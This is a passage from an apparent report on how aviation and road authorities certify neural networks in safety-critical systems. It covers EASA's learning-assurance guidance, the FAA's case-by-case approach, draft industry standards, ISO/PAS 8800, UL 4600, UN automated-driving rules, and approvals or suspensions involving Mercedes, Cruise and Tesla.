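The last step follows from the others, so the argument is only as strong as its premises and its surrounding assumptions. The main ones are these:

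- The network does not change after training.
- Engineers can define the foreseeable operating conditions, and both the development data and the separate test data represent them.
- The filter can recognise images that are too different from the training data.
- The camera units process images in exactly the same way in training, testing and flight, and the developer verifies that processing separately.
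- The flight management system meets the extra requirements placed on it, which the developer also verifies separately, under existing standards.
- The safety assessment has found every failure condition.

Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the last assumption is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. Their open questions include how to define an abnormal image and how to test whether data are representative.

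The list of failure conditions may be easier to complete than it sounds. The network produces only two numbers, so the only failures visible from outside are a wrong answer, a late answer or no answer. Engineers can list "wrong angle" without knowing which images will cause it. A safeguard that catches any wrong angle would also cover causes that nobody had imagined, such as an unusual reflection on a wet runway.

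That safeguard is difficult to build. In the GE design, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But the design does not require the networks to differ or to be trained on different data, so all three could make the same mistake without triggering the announcement. This could happen at night, when the example network is least accurate.

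The filter may not help either. If it blocks an image, its network gives no answer, and if all three filters block their images, the aircraft loses its steering data, which the hazard assessment also classifies as catastrophic. An announcement is of little use in the version where nobody can take over. Paul and colleagues offer the three copies only as a simple example of a safeguard, and a real design could add a different kind of sensor.

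Their requirements are also only examples. The network must calculate the aircraft's angle to the runway, but the requirements do not specify an acceptable error or mention the sideways distance. Another requires the training data to include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the answer. This controls how developers make the network, not what it does, and it does not cover unknown variations.

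The study provides a way to organise evidence but not the evidence itself. When the researchers chose this system from four candidates, they gave existing verification evidence a weight of zero. An applicant would still have to support each premise, and the authority would have to decide how much evidence is enough for level A.

Another FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published a month earlier, also considered safeguards outside the network. It assessed run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches the learned component and can switch to a simpler backup, and contingency management, which covers what the aircraft does when something goes wrong. It recommended more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI, and found that developers need better ways to manage the uncertainty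 in a model's answers. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its findings may be older than the publication date suggests.

### Why advisory functions fit the existing rules

The projects differ most in how they protect the aircraft from behaviour that nobody specified.

| Project | Level | Status | Protection against unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader with one network | D | Research study | The pilot can see the signs |
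| Sign reader with two networks | C | Research study | A monitor compares the networks |
| Cruise-altitude adviser | D | FAA approved the method, but no product approval reported | The pilot decides |
| PilotEye | Unclear | Missed its forecast date in Europe, later outcome unclear | The pilot keeps looking out |
| Runway alignment | A (assumed) | Research study | The flight management system compares three networks |

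Small advisory functions fit the existing rules because level D requires little evidence about how any software works internally. The published account of the Collins project therefore gives no sign that the FAA accepted less evidence for a network than it would have for a conventional program. But the same evidence may give less assurance about a network. A programmer writing level D software normally has a design in mind and can usually explain each line, even though the standard does not require proof. Nobody can explain a network's weights this way, so its developer has no similar understanding to rely on if a test misses something.

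Innocuity is the hardest of the three properties to support because it concerns behaviour that nobody has written down. Developers can check correctness by comparing the network's answers with requirements or labelled examples, and for intent, engineers and pilots can at least read the requirements and ask what is missing. DO-178C deals with unintended behaviour in programs by requiring the developer to account for every piece of code. The level C and level A studies both replace that step with a check on the network's answers during flight.

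Such a check needs a source of information that does not share the network's mistakes. A pilot who has several minutes to consider a suggested altitude can be that source. After touchdown, an aircraft may drift off the runway within seconds, so the check would have to be automatic. Existing automatic landing systems can follow a radio beam along the centre line, which could also be used to check the network. But an aircraft that can receive the beam has much less need of the network, and at an airport without a beam the network would have to work without this check.

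## What aviation authorities accept in place of design understanding

EASA and the FAA want evidence about a network's training data, its training process and the finished network's performance. Neither has asked developers to explain what each weight does. Both expect the first networks to do jobs where a failure could cause only limited harm. EASA wrote general guidance before it had approved any learned system, while the FAA agrees with each applicant on the evidence for their project and leaves general standards for later.

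### EASA's concept papers

EASA sets out its approach in a series of concept papers. The first appeared in December 2021 and Issue 2 in March 2024. EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of objectives but not yet definitive guidance. Applicants can use it until formal rules exist. EASA can apply its objectives to a particular project through a special condition (an extra requirement for a novel feature) or a certification review item (the European counterpart of the FAA's issue paper).

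Issue 2 sorts learned systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works as part of a team with one, and a Level 3 system acts largely on its own. Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. The low-altitude warning would be Level 1 because it only informs the crew, but it would be assurance level A if its failure could be catastrophic.

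The problems EASA lists for its guidance to address include "limits to human comprehension" of how a learned system behaves and the need to ensure the absence of unintended behaviour. DO-178C solves both together, since a developer who can account for every line of code has also looked for behaviour nobody asked for, but EASA needed a separate answer to each.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

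EASA's main substitute for design understanding is learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. EASA's definition also requires the component to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and to perform well enough on new and disturbed inputs.

The phrase about a specified level of performance is the biggest departure from DO-178C. If a reviewer finds one combination of readings that makes the three-condition warning program give the wrong answer, the program has a fault that the developer must fix or justify leaving. But a runway detector required to find 99% of runways can miss one in a hundred and still meet its requirement.

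The W-shaped process takes its name from the V in which engineers usually draw a conventional project, with requirements and design down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning. For the low-altitude warning, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers write requirements for the warning and define its operational design domain, such as approaches with the gear up or down at descent rates from 0 to 3,000 feet per minute.
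2. They write requirements for the data, collect and label recorded approaches, check the labels, and divide the recordings into separate sets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
3. They train several networks and record the data, settings and software that produced each one.
4. They test the chosen network on the final set against performance measures that they fixed earlier. They also estimate how much worse it could do on new approaches, and disturb the readings to see whether its answers hold.
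5. They convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the converted network on that computer, and then test the whole warning system against the original requirements.

The second step offers the best chance of catching the network that ignores the landing gear. An engineer who lists the combinations of gear position and descent rate would notice that the recordings contain no gentle approach with the wheels up, and could stage some. If nobody notices the gap then, the final test will probably miss the faulty network too, because the test recordings come from the same flights. The reviewer therefore relies on understanding the operating conditions and the data rather than the design. This works well for a network that takes three readings, but the conditions that matter to a camera are much harder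 to list. The developers of the sign reader, for example, left out night.

Each part of this process has a rough counterpart in DO-178C.

| Purpose | Evidence for a program | Nearest evidence for a network under EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Show where the design came from | Links from each requirement to the code | Links from each version of the network to its data and training run |
| Check the design against its requirements | Reviews of low-level requirements and code | Checks of the data and labels, and tests on separate data |
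| Find behaviour that nobody asked for | Trace data and structural coverage | Tests with disturbed, rare and abnormal inputs |
| Trust the tools | Qualification of a code generator whose output nobody checks | Qualification of the training software, if the developer claims credit for it |
| Keep the design intact on the aircraft | Tests of the compiled code on the aircraft's computer | Evidence that conversion has not made the network worse |

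The first row illustrates how the counterparts differ. After an accident, an investigator could use EASA's links to reproduce the warning network's 41 numbers and might find the wrong labels or missing flights that caused a mistake, but still could not work out what the seventeenth weight is for.

The fourth row is less demanding than it appears. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software and concentrate on the fixed network it produces. Most of the evidence therefore comes from testing that network. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, one of the subjects of the MLEAP project.

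### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA also expects a safety-related learned system to be explainable, meaning that people can get understandable, reliable and timely information about how it produces its results. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need what EASA calls development explainability, while pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability as they use the system.

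For engineers, suitable techniques include rule extraction, which means finding a simple rule that reproduces most of a network's answers, and heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced an answer. Rule extraction could work very well on the low-altitude warning. An engineer who extracted the rule "low AND fast" from the faulty network would see that the landing gear condition was missing. A heat map of a runway image is much weaker evidence, because it may show that the network relied on the runway in that image but not what it will rely on in the next one.

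Operational explanations don't have to reveal anything about the weights. The warning might come with a light showing whether the gear or the descent rate had set it off, so that the crew would know what to correct. Developers also have to record data while the system is in service, so that they can monitor its safety and investigators can reconstruct what it did.

A good explanation in the cockpit helps the pilot act as a safeguard, but EASA doesn't treat the pilot as a sufficient safeguard. In a paper for the Asia-Pacific region's aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little. An applicant has to show that the person has a workable role, with training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover.

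EASA acknowledged the limits of explanation when it introduced learning assurance, describing the aim as "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, where developers cannot fully see into a model's logic, "additional safety measures are expected to mitigate residual risks". Issue 2 has a separate chapter on such measures, which could include a conventional monitor or a simpler backup that takes over when the network's outputs look wrong.

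Under DO-178C, a developer cannot leave part of a level C program unexplained and compensate with a monitor, although the developer might use the monitor to argue that the program belongs at a lower level. EASA does allow this substitution for neural networks. As in the runway alignment study, the monitor protects the aircraft only if it can detect when the network is wrong.

### The limits that come with the framework

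EASA limits where applicants may use this allowance. At first, it will accept only applications whose learned component contains no level A or B items. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's programme manager for AI, has explained that the main difficulty is moving from assuring development to assuring learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance techniques, and expect EASA to revisit it as techniques improve.

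Developers cannot avoid this limit by making a network one part of a larger system, because EASA does not lower a learned component's level for that reason. If it did, they could put a level C network inside a level A function, add a monitor, and get the network approved for the kind of job the limit is meant to exclude.

The network must also stay frozen in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the initial scope as systems that learn offline from labelled examples (supervised learning). EASA's guidance for unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, extends only to level D. If the developer moves the frozen network to another computer, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over, and the developer must work out which objectives to repeat.

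These limits appear to be affecting what companies propose. EASA reported in Issue 2 that most applicants still wanted to use machine learning, but that the high safety standards in aviation regulations were pushing some back towards programs that reason from human-written rules. Developers can read and trace those rules.

EASA proposes that a learned tool used on the ground may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without checking it, the developer has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-330 already applies a similar rule to conventional software tools.

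### Proposed Issue 3 and the first draft rules

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems, including operations where the responsible person is elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with written rules.

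The announcement doesn't mention the limits on assurance levels, and neither does EASA's September paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities. EASA could accept a wider range of techniques without raising the limit, for example by allowing reinforcement learning only at level D. But a system that operates without a person nearby will often have functions whose failure could be catastrophic, so the limit will eventually conflict with the new scope. It is unclear whether the final version will keep the limit at level C.

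The proposed rules are clearer on this. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025 as the first step towards turning the guidance into regulation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says the proposal "deliberately sets boundaries". It keeps both kinds of limit, initially restricting how critical a learned system may be and barring safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would retrain networks offline and introduce each update as a documented change. EASA's statement does not give the highest level of criticality it would allow.

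According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. It is a general framework that does not yet specify how a maker of large aeroplanes or an air traffic control provider would have to apply it. EASA has planned a second proposal to connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

Both proposals respond to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Act affects aviation mainly by amending the EU's basic aviation safety regulation, so that new aviation rules must take those requirements into account. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*,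 2025). The European Parliament gave final approval to an amended version of the proposal on 16 June 2026. The rules for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by their own EU legislation now apply from 2 August 2028 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*).

The delay probably takes some pressure off EASA, which is behind its own schedule. It had planned the second proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published it or responded to comments on the first proposal, which had closed in March. Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, show EASA's current phase of work on AI running until 2027. Until the second proposal becomes law, European applicants will continue to agree with EASA, project by project, on what evidence to provide, much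 as American applicants do with the FAA.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA began looking at machine learning in aircraft around 2021 and held technical meetings with industry over the next two years. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out seven principles instead of detailed requirements. Under the roadmap, applicants should work within existing certification processes, and the FAA will consider new methods only where the existing ones are clearly inadequate. The FAA will approve "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, before "learning" systems, which keep changing. It also expects to start with low-risk functions at level D, as it did with Collins's cruise-altitude adviser, and to move to higher-risk functions as it gains experience.

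The FAA's roadmap starts at level D as a matter of sequence. Unlike EASA's policy, it does not appear to exclude level A or B. However, an applicant who proposed a level A network today would have to persuade the FAA without a published method to follow, which in practice could be as effective a barrier as a formal limit.

One principle is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. Designers and developers remain accountable, and applicants will have to show that a system's decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Because of the "or," oversight may be enough where understanding isn't possible. That would suit an advisory function with an attentive pilot, but not a system that steers an aircraft along a runway.

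In its meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to base each system's requirements on these characteristics, then provide evidence that the system in the aircraft meets those requirements. The last column below applies the characteristics to the warning network that learned to ignore the landing gear.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Would it expose the fault? |
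|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's answers agree with the right answers in the data | No, because the network matches every label |
| Behaviour | The model's answers inside its operational design domain and outside it | Only if somebody tries a gentle approach with the wheels up |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the errors the model will make in use | No, unless the test data include such approaches |
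| Level of confidence | How good the model's answers are, in statistical terms | No, for the same reason |
| Sensitivity | How much the answer changes when an input changes | Yes, because changing the gear reading alone never changes the answer |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the range of valid inputs | Yes, if the engineer checks combinations of gear and descent rate |

Two of the six could therefore reveal a fault that labelled tests would miss, without the engineer having to examine the weights. Sensitivity is especially useful for the warning, because the engineer can switch the "gear up" input on and off. A runway detector has no single input like this, because the relevant information in an image is spread over thousands of pixels.

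The FAA defines a model's answers inside the operational design domain as intended behaviour and its answers outside the domain as unintended. By that definition, the faulty network's silence on a gentle wheels-up approach is intended, because such an approach is well within the conditions it was built for. Under DO-178C, whether behaviour is intended depends on whether a requirement calls for it, whatever the inputs are. An applicant who copied the FAA's wording into a safety case and searched for unintended behaviour only outside the domain would miss this failure.

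### The draft industry standard

The FAA says it relies on industry standards where they exist, and both it and EASA are waiting for one on machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, set up in 2019, is drafting these development guidelines for aircraft systems that contain machine learning (SAE's ARP6983, EUROCAE's ED-324). Once published, they could do for learned components what DO-178C does for software. The existing standards would continue to apply to the conventional code and hardware around the network.

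SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, compares conventional software with complex learned models. Engineers design conventional software for other people to read, and its code traces to functional requirements. People cannot directly understand the design of a learned model, and its details do not trace directly to what the aircraft needs. The committee does not claim that it can restore this understanding. Its draft instead offers a controlled process, with requirements for performance and data quality and objectives that become stricter as the possible harm increases.

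The committee describes the approach as performance-based and says that in machine learning, safety is "synonymous with performance at thresholds". That claim is disputable because performance is an average over the test data, and an average can hide a serious fault such as ignoring the landing gear. The draft also has objectives meant to limit unintended behaviour, so it evidently doesn't rely on the threshold alone.

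The standard's first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen, and only up to level C. Engineers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and if it gives a level above C, they cannot use the standard. Its scope includes air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft but excludes information security and human factors. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

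Publication is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

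EASA is mainly concerned about the timing of the draft, because it wants to rely on the standard in its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished model.

This complaint is consistent with the agency's acceptance of DO-178C, which is itself largely about process, because a DO-178C process produces requirements, a design and code that a reviewer can compare with one another. A team could follow every step of a learning process, document it perfectly and still end up with the network that ignores the gear, and a reviewer might find no sign of the fault in the documents. Evidence about the finished product therefore matters more for a network than for a program.

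The process still matters, because the test data can be missing the same cases as the training data, and reviewing how the developer chose the data is one of the few ways to find out. The six characteristics and the draft standard complement each other, so authorities could reasonably ask an applicant for both. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three manufacturers, warn that if the authorities don't converge, companies will have to certify the same system twice, which might make learned systems too expensive to develop.

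### Manufacturers and pilots

Manufacturers and pilots both say that learned systems should meet the same standards as everything else on an aircraft, but they mean quite different things by this.

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents American manufacturers, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that learned systems should face the same safety requirements as other systems doing the same job. It wants regulators to judge the safety of the whole system rather than regulate the model, to start with lower-risk uses, and to write new rules only where existing ones leave gaps. The AIA thinks current certification methods largely suit models that stay fixed after training.

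The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators must certify AI systems to the same standards as any other system, including the requirement that people can understand them. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. It also says people should remain the only decision-makers.

The disagreement is over whether design understanding is part of the standard or just one way of meeting it. DO-178C partly favours the manufacturers, because it accepts alternative methods that satisfy its objectives. But from level C upwards those objectives include low-level requirements, traceable code and structural coverage, which a trained network cannot meet as written. A level C network would therefore fail if it faced exactly the same requirements as a level C program, so the AIA's principle helps manufacturers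 only if "requirements" means the safety of the result, such as how often a failure may happen. Developers could then use any evidence of that safety.

The pilots' position is stricter than existing practice for low-criticality software. A rule against all black boxes would require more of a level D cruise-altitude adviser built with a neural network than DO-178C requires of one built with conventional code. The AIA objects to this kind of unequal treatment. The pilots have a stronger case at level C and above, where authorities already check that the design is understood.

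A manufacturer could object to EASA's limit on levels A and B, since EASA would consider a program for a level B function but refuse a network that performed equally well. EASA could reply that test performance is only part of what it requires of the program.

### Whether any authority has approved a network

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record that EASA or the FAA has formally approved an aircraft system containing a neural network under these arrangements. The first European approvals had been forecast to come by the end of 2025. Soudain had said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026 and that EASA was working on several AI certification projects, including special conditions for large aeroplanes, according to CAPA's June 2026 news brief *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

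Nobody seems to have announced that the traffic detection system passed. In July 2026, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance, with traceability and explainability among the main obstacles. In September, EASA listed its recent AI work for other authorities, including papers, a rule proposal and research, but no approved product.

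An approval could have gone unnoticed, because authorities often keep the documents they agree with applicants confidential, and a company might not advertise that a minor function uses a network. But the first approval would be a commercial achievement that the company would have strong reason to publicise, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it had not happened.

### A lower bar or a limit on use

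EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and its guidance is meant to provide the same confidence as conventional methods. Whether the guidance achieves this depends on the assurance level.

| Level | Evidence about the inside of a program | Position for a network in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| D | Very little | Same software objectives, with added evidence about data and training |
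| C | Low-level requirements, traceable code, statement coverage | Learning assurance, explanations and mitigation of the remaining risk |
| A and B | The same, with stricter coverage and more independent checks | Not accepted at first |

At level D, authorities ask for at least as much evidence for a neural network as for a conventional program, though that evidence may give less assurance about a network. At levels A and B, EASA has kept its existing requirements and rejects networks because they cannot yet meet them.

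EASA has made a real concession at level C. The developer of an ordinary level C program must trace its code to low-level requirements, but the developer of a neural network may be able to meet EASA's objectives without any equivalent trace. In return, EASA asks for things DO-178C does not, such as evidence that the data represent the operating conditions and a limit on errors with new inputs. Nobody has yet shown that these additions make up for what is missing, and the experiments on coverage, redundancy and test statistics give reasons to doubt it for functions that use cameras.

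The ceiling suggests that EASA shares some of that doubt. If learning assurance already gave as much confidence as DO-178C, EASA would have little reason to refuse it at level B. EASA says it needs more experience with the techniques, which is compatible with this. An authority may reasonably accept an unproven method where a failure would be major but not where it would be catastrophic, and engineers have usually introduced new technology into aircraft this way.

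EASA is under pressure to raise the limit because manufacturers want networks mainly for jobs that conventional programs do badly, such as interpreting camera images for an aircraft that lands or taxis itself, and many of those functions are level A or B. Approvals at level D would provide little evidence that networks are safe enough for higher levels, because failures at level D do so little harm that a network's mistakes could go unreported for years.

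## What road and rail authorities accept

Aviation authorities have kept neural networks out of the most critical functions, but cars that depend on neural networks already carry passengers without a driver. Road authorities judge these cars mainly by how they behave and how their makers manage safety. None appears to have required an explanation of what a network's weights do. Railways have run some driverless trains for decades, but with conventional software. Learned components that watch the track are still in trials.

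### ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers have had guidance on AI since December 2024, when ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It extends two standards to vehicle components that use AI: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm without a malfunction. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) sooner than a full standard. According to the document's introduction, uses of AI vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead write an assurance argument for each project.

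*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies part of that document to a network that finds stop signs. Each safety requirement for the network must trace to a requirement on the vehicle or to a known cause of error, and each data requirement must trace to a safety requirement. Developers must also provide evidence that gives confidence that the network has no unintended functionality. They report any known weakness, and the conditions in which it appears, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

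| Stage | Requirement in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Finds stop signs in 95% of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of one, and places them within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across the listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage |
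| Data | Images of every workable combination of those conditions |

The links between these stages are easy to follow, but each one loses information. For example, a detector would meet the 95% requirement if it missed the same one stop sign in twenty in every frame and found all the others. Misses scattered over many frames would matter much less, because the car would have other chances to detect each sign.

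Mean average precision has a similar weakness. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and the measure averages precision over every share of real signs the detector might find, from none to all. A detector that found 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, but never found the rest, would score 0.90. It would pass the network requirement but fail the detector requirement that the score is supposed to represent. Hawkins does warn that developers must justify the chosen threshold against the earlier requirements.

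The data requirement is also hard to meet. The six conditions have three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 types of sign in every combination would take up to 74,304 images, and the example has about 52,000. Some combinations could never occur, and the developers fill gaps with synthetic fog, rain and glare. They would still need to show that the synthetic images resemble real ones.

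Reviewers can find all these gaps by reading a few pages, without looking at the network, because people wrote each requirement in words. But as under EASA's guidance, the requirements can be traced only as far as the training data. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general but not deep neural networks in detail.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 and a third edition in 2023. Philip Koopman, one of the claimants' experts in the Toyota case, led the drafting. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it requires the developer to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A small part of one might look like this:

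```
Claim: the taxi stops at stop signs reliably enough
  Claim: the network finds each sign in time
    Evidence: results on images that its developers never used
  Claim: those images resemble the streets where the taxi works
    Evidence: comparison with recordings from those streets
  Claim: the taxi still stops if the network misses a sign
    Evidence: tests with the sign covered and its position on a map
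```

UL 4600 lists topics for the safety case to address, along with common mistakes in arguing about them. Some topics are mandatory, and the developer can set others aside with a reason. The standard does not require a set mileage or a road test, and it gives no figure for acceptable risk. For a learned component, the developer has to argue that the training and test data are suitable, that small variations in the input do not cause dangerous errors, and that later changes to the network will be safe. An independent assessor then checks the safety case.

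Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case once vehicles are in service. If the safety case assumes that the network misses fewer than one sign in 10,000, for instance, they have to keep counting misses. A conventional safety argument can include such measurements too, but they matter more for a learned component because its test data may leave out something common on the road.

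The weakness of a safety case is that people write it to persuade. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed serious fire hazards, and that its writers had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. An assessor has to look for what the argument leaves out, which takes as much skill as writing it.

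### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which do not cover how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has mostly been working out how the existing rules apply to automated vehicles. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a research project that reviewed 81 standards to see how they apply to unconventional designs.

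Most federal control of vehicles comes after they are sold. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, and some require very little.

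UL 4600 is voluntary under this system. A company can ignore it or write a safety case in some other form, and does not have to show any safety case to the federal government before deployment.

### Type approval and the UN regulation on automated driving

To get a type of vehicle approved in Europe, the manufacturer applies to a national authority, and an inspection company working for the authority tests the vehicle and examines documents. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. The EU also has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

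On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, members voted for identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

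The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless enough members object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official told AFP to expect it in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month", which does not fit the objection period.

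The UN rules on automated driving have no special category for neural networks, and so no equivalent of rail's "not recommended" grade. An automated vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that to show this, the manufacturer needs a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority reviews. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters put more weight on these and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

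Under mutual recognition, a lenient review by one authority could open the whole market. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, wrote that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the rules. The Alliance supports safety cases in principle, but objects that nobody has defined how to measure a competent and careful driver. It wants NHTSA to check documents afterwards instead of approving them in advance.

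The Alliance also worries that claimants could obtain safety cases and use them in court. That would expose companies to more lawsuits, but it would also give an expert who cannot read the network's weights something to examine in a case like Toyota's. The Alliance has a clear interest in lighter oversight, but its point about measuring a careful driver is sound.

Negotiators are already planning changes. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments on managing failures across a whole fleet and listed parts of the safety-case rules that need more work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For AI, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid special tests for AI products and repeat approvals for updated models. Repeat approvals would be slow for networks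 that change every few weeks. But the proposal focuses on process instead of the finished model, which is the weakness the FAA sees in aviation's draft standard.

### What authorities examined in three cases

**Mercedes-Benz's lane-keeping system.** In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Drive Pilot, which drives the car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It did so under UN Regulation No. 157, which at the time allowed such systems up to 60 km/h. Much of that regulation consists of behaviour that testers can check on a track. For example, if another car cuts in front, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than:

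```
(speed difference) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s
```

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the gap is smaller, the system may fail to avoid the crash and still comply.

The manufacturer must also explain its safety concept, outline the software architecture and identify its design methods and tools. An auditor reviews these documents, so the assessment covers the car's design as well as its performance in tests. But the outline can show a neural network that processes camera images as a single box, and no rule requires the manufacturer to explain what the network has learned.

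**Driverless taxis in California.** A company needs permits from two state agencies to carry paying passengers without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asks where and in what conditions the cars will operate, how the company tested them and what collisions occurred. The company must also certify that it considers the cars safe. The Public Utilities Commission asks for a passenger safety plan. In August 2023 it allowed Cruise and Waymo, the two companies then running such taxis, to charge fares throughout San Francisco at all hours. Neither agency required an explanation of the cars' neural networks to grant a permit, and the state did not run its own driving test.

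Less than two months later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were unsafe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. The state could act quickly because it had the power to suspend the permits, but the evidence that led it to do so came from a crash that injured a pedestrian.

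**Tesla's supervised driving software in Europe.** Tesla calls the system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), although the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. It uses end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to turn camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. Elon Musk said in 2024 that a new version had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. The rules written in that code were the part of the system that a reviewer could have traced.

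United Nations Regulation No. 171 sets minimum safety requirements for driver assistance, regardless of the technology. The new UN regulation on automated driving does not cover these systems. If a new system does not fit the existing rules, EU law lets one country approve it provisionally if the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's software on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of tests, as CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* reported. The RDW concluded that proper use of the system benefits road safety. It also said that the American and European versions are not comparable, so Tesla cannot simply count American mileage as evidence for the European version.

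By October, drivers could use the system in eight European countries. Germany reportedly backed approval across the EU after talks with Tesla about speeding and liability, and Tesla offered to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). In November the RDW reportedly approved changes that cap speeding at 10% above the limit, down from 50% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). EU countries may vote on 15 December, according to a European Transport Safety Council briefing (*Q&A*, 2026).

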